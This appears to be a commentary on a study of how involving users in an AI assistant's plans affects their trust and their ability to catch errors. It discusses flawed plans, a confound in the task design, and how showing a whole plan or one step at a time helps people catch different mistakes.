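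Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and correct errors as the assistant worked, but it didn't make their trust better calibrated at either stage. Plausible plans, He and colleagues suggest, misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Taking part also took a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people who edited the plan made it worse.

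The flaws could be hard to see because the assistant turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action. If a step contained two currency transactions, the assistant might carry out only one, even though a person reading the plan could find both. The tutorial explained this rule, but people had to remember it and apply it to text that otherwise looked complete.

The results for trust are harder to interpret because the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier all came with flawed plans, while the three less risky tasks all came with correct ones. Someone who distrusted the assistant with money and repairs but trusted it with alarms and travel would have judged every original plan correctly without reading any of them. A correct judgement therefore doesn't show that a person had found the flaw.

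The experiment varied how much people could intervene as well as whether they saw a whole plan or single steps. People who edited a plan then judged something they had partly written. Someone who corrected one of two flaws might trust the plan more than before, even though it would still fail. To isolate the effect of scope, researchers would have to show some people the full plan and others one step at a time, give everyone the same power to stop the assistant, and put the same errors in both versions.

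The two kinds of display would probably help people catch different errors. Suppose a user asks for two currency transactions and the assistant leaves the second out of its plan. Someone who approves one step at a time will see only correct steps and may not realise that one is missing until the assistant has finished. But if the plan is correct and the assistant enters $50,000 instead of $5,000 while carrying out a step, only someone who checks that step can stop the mistake.
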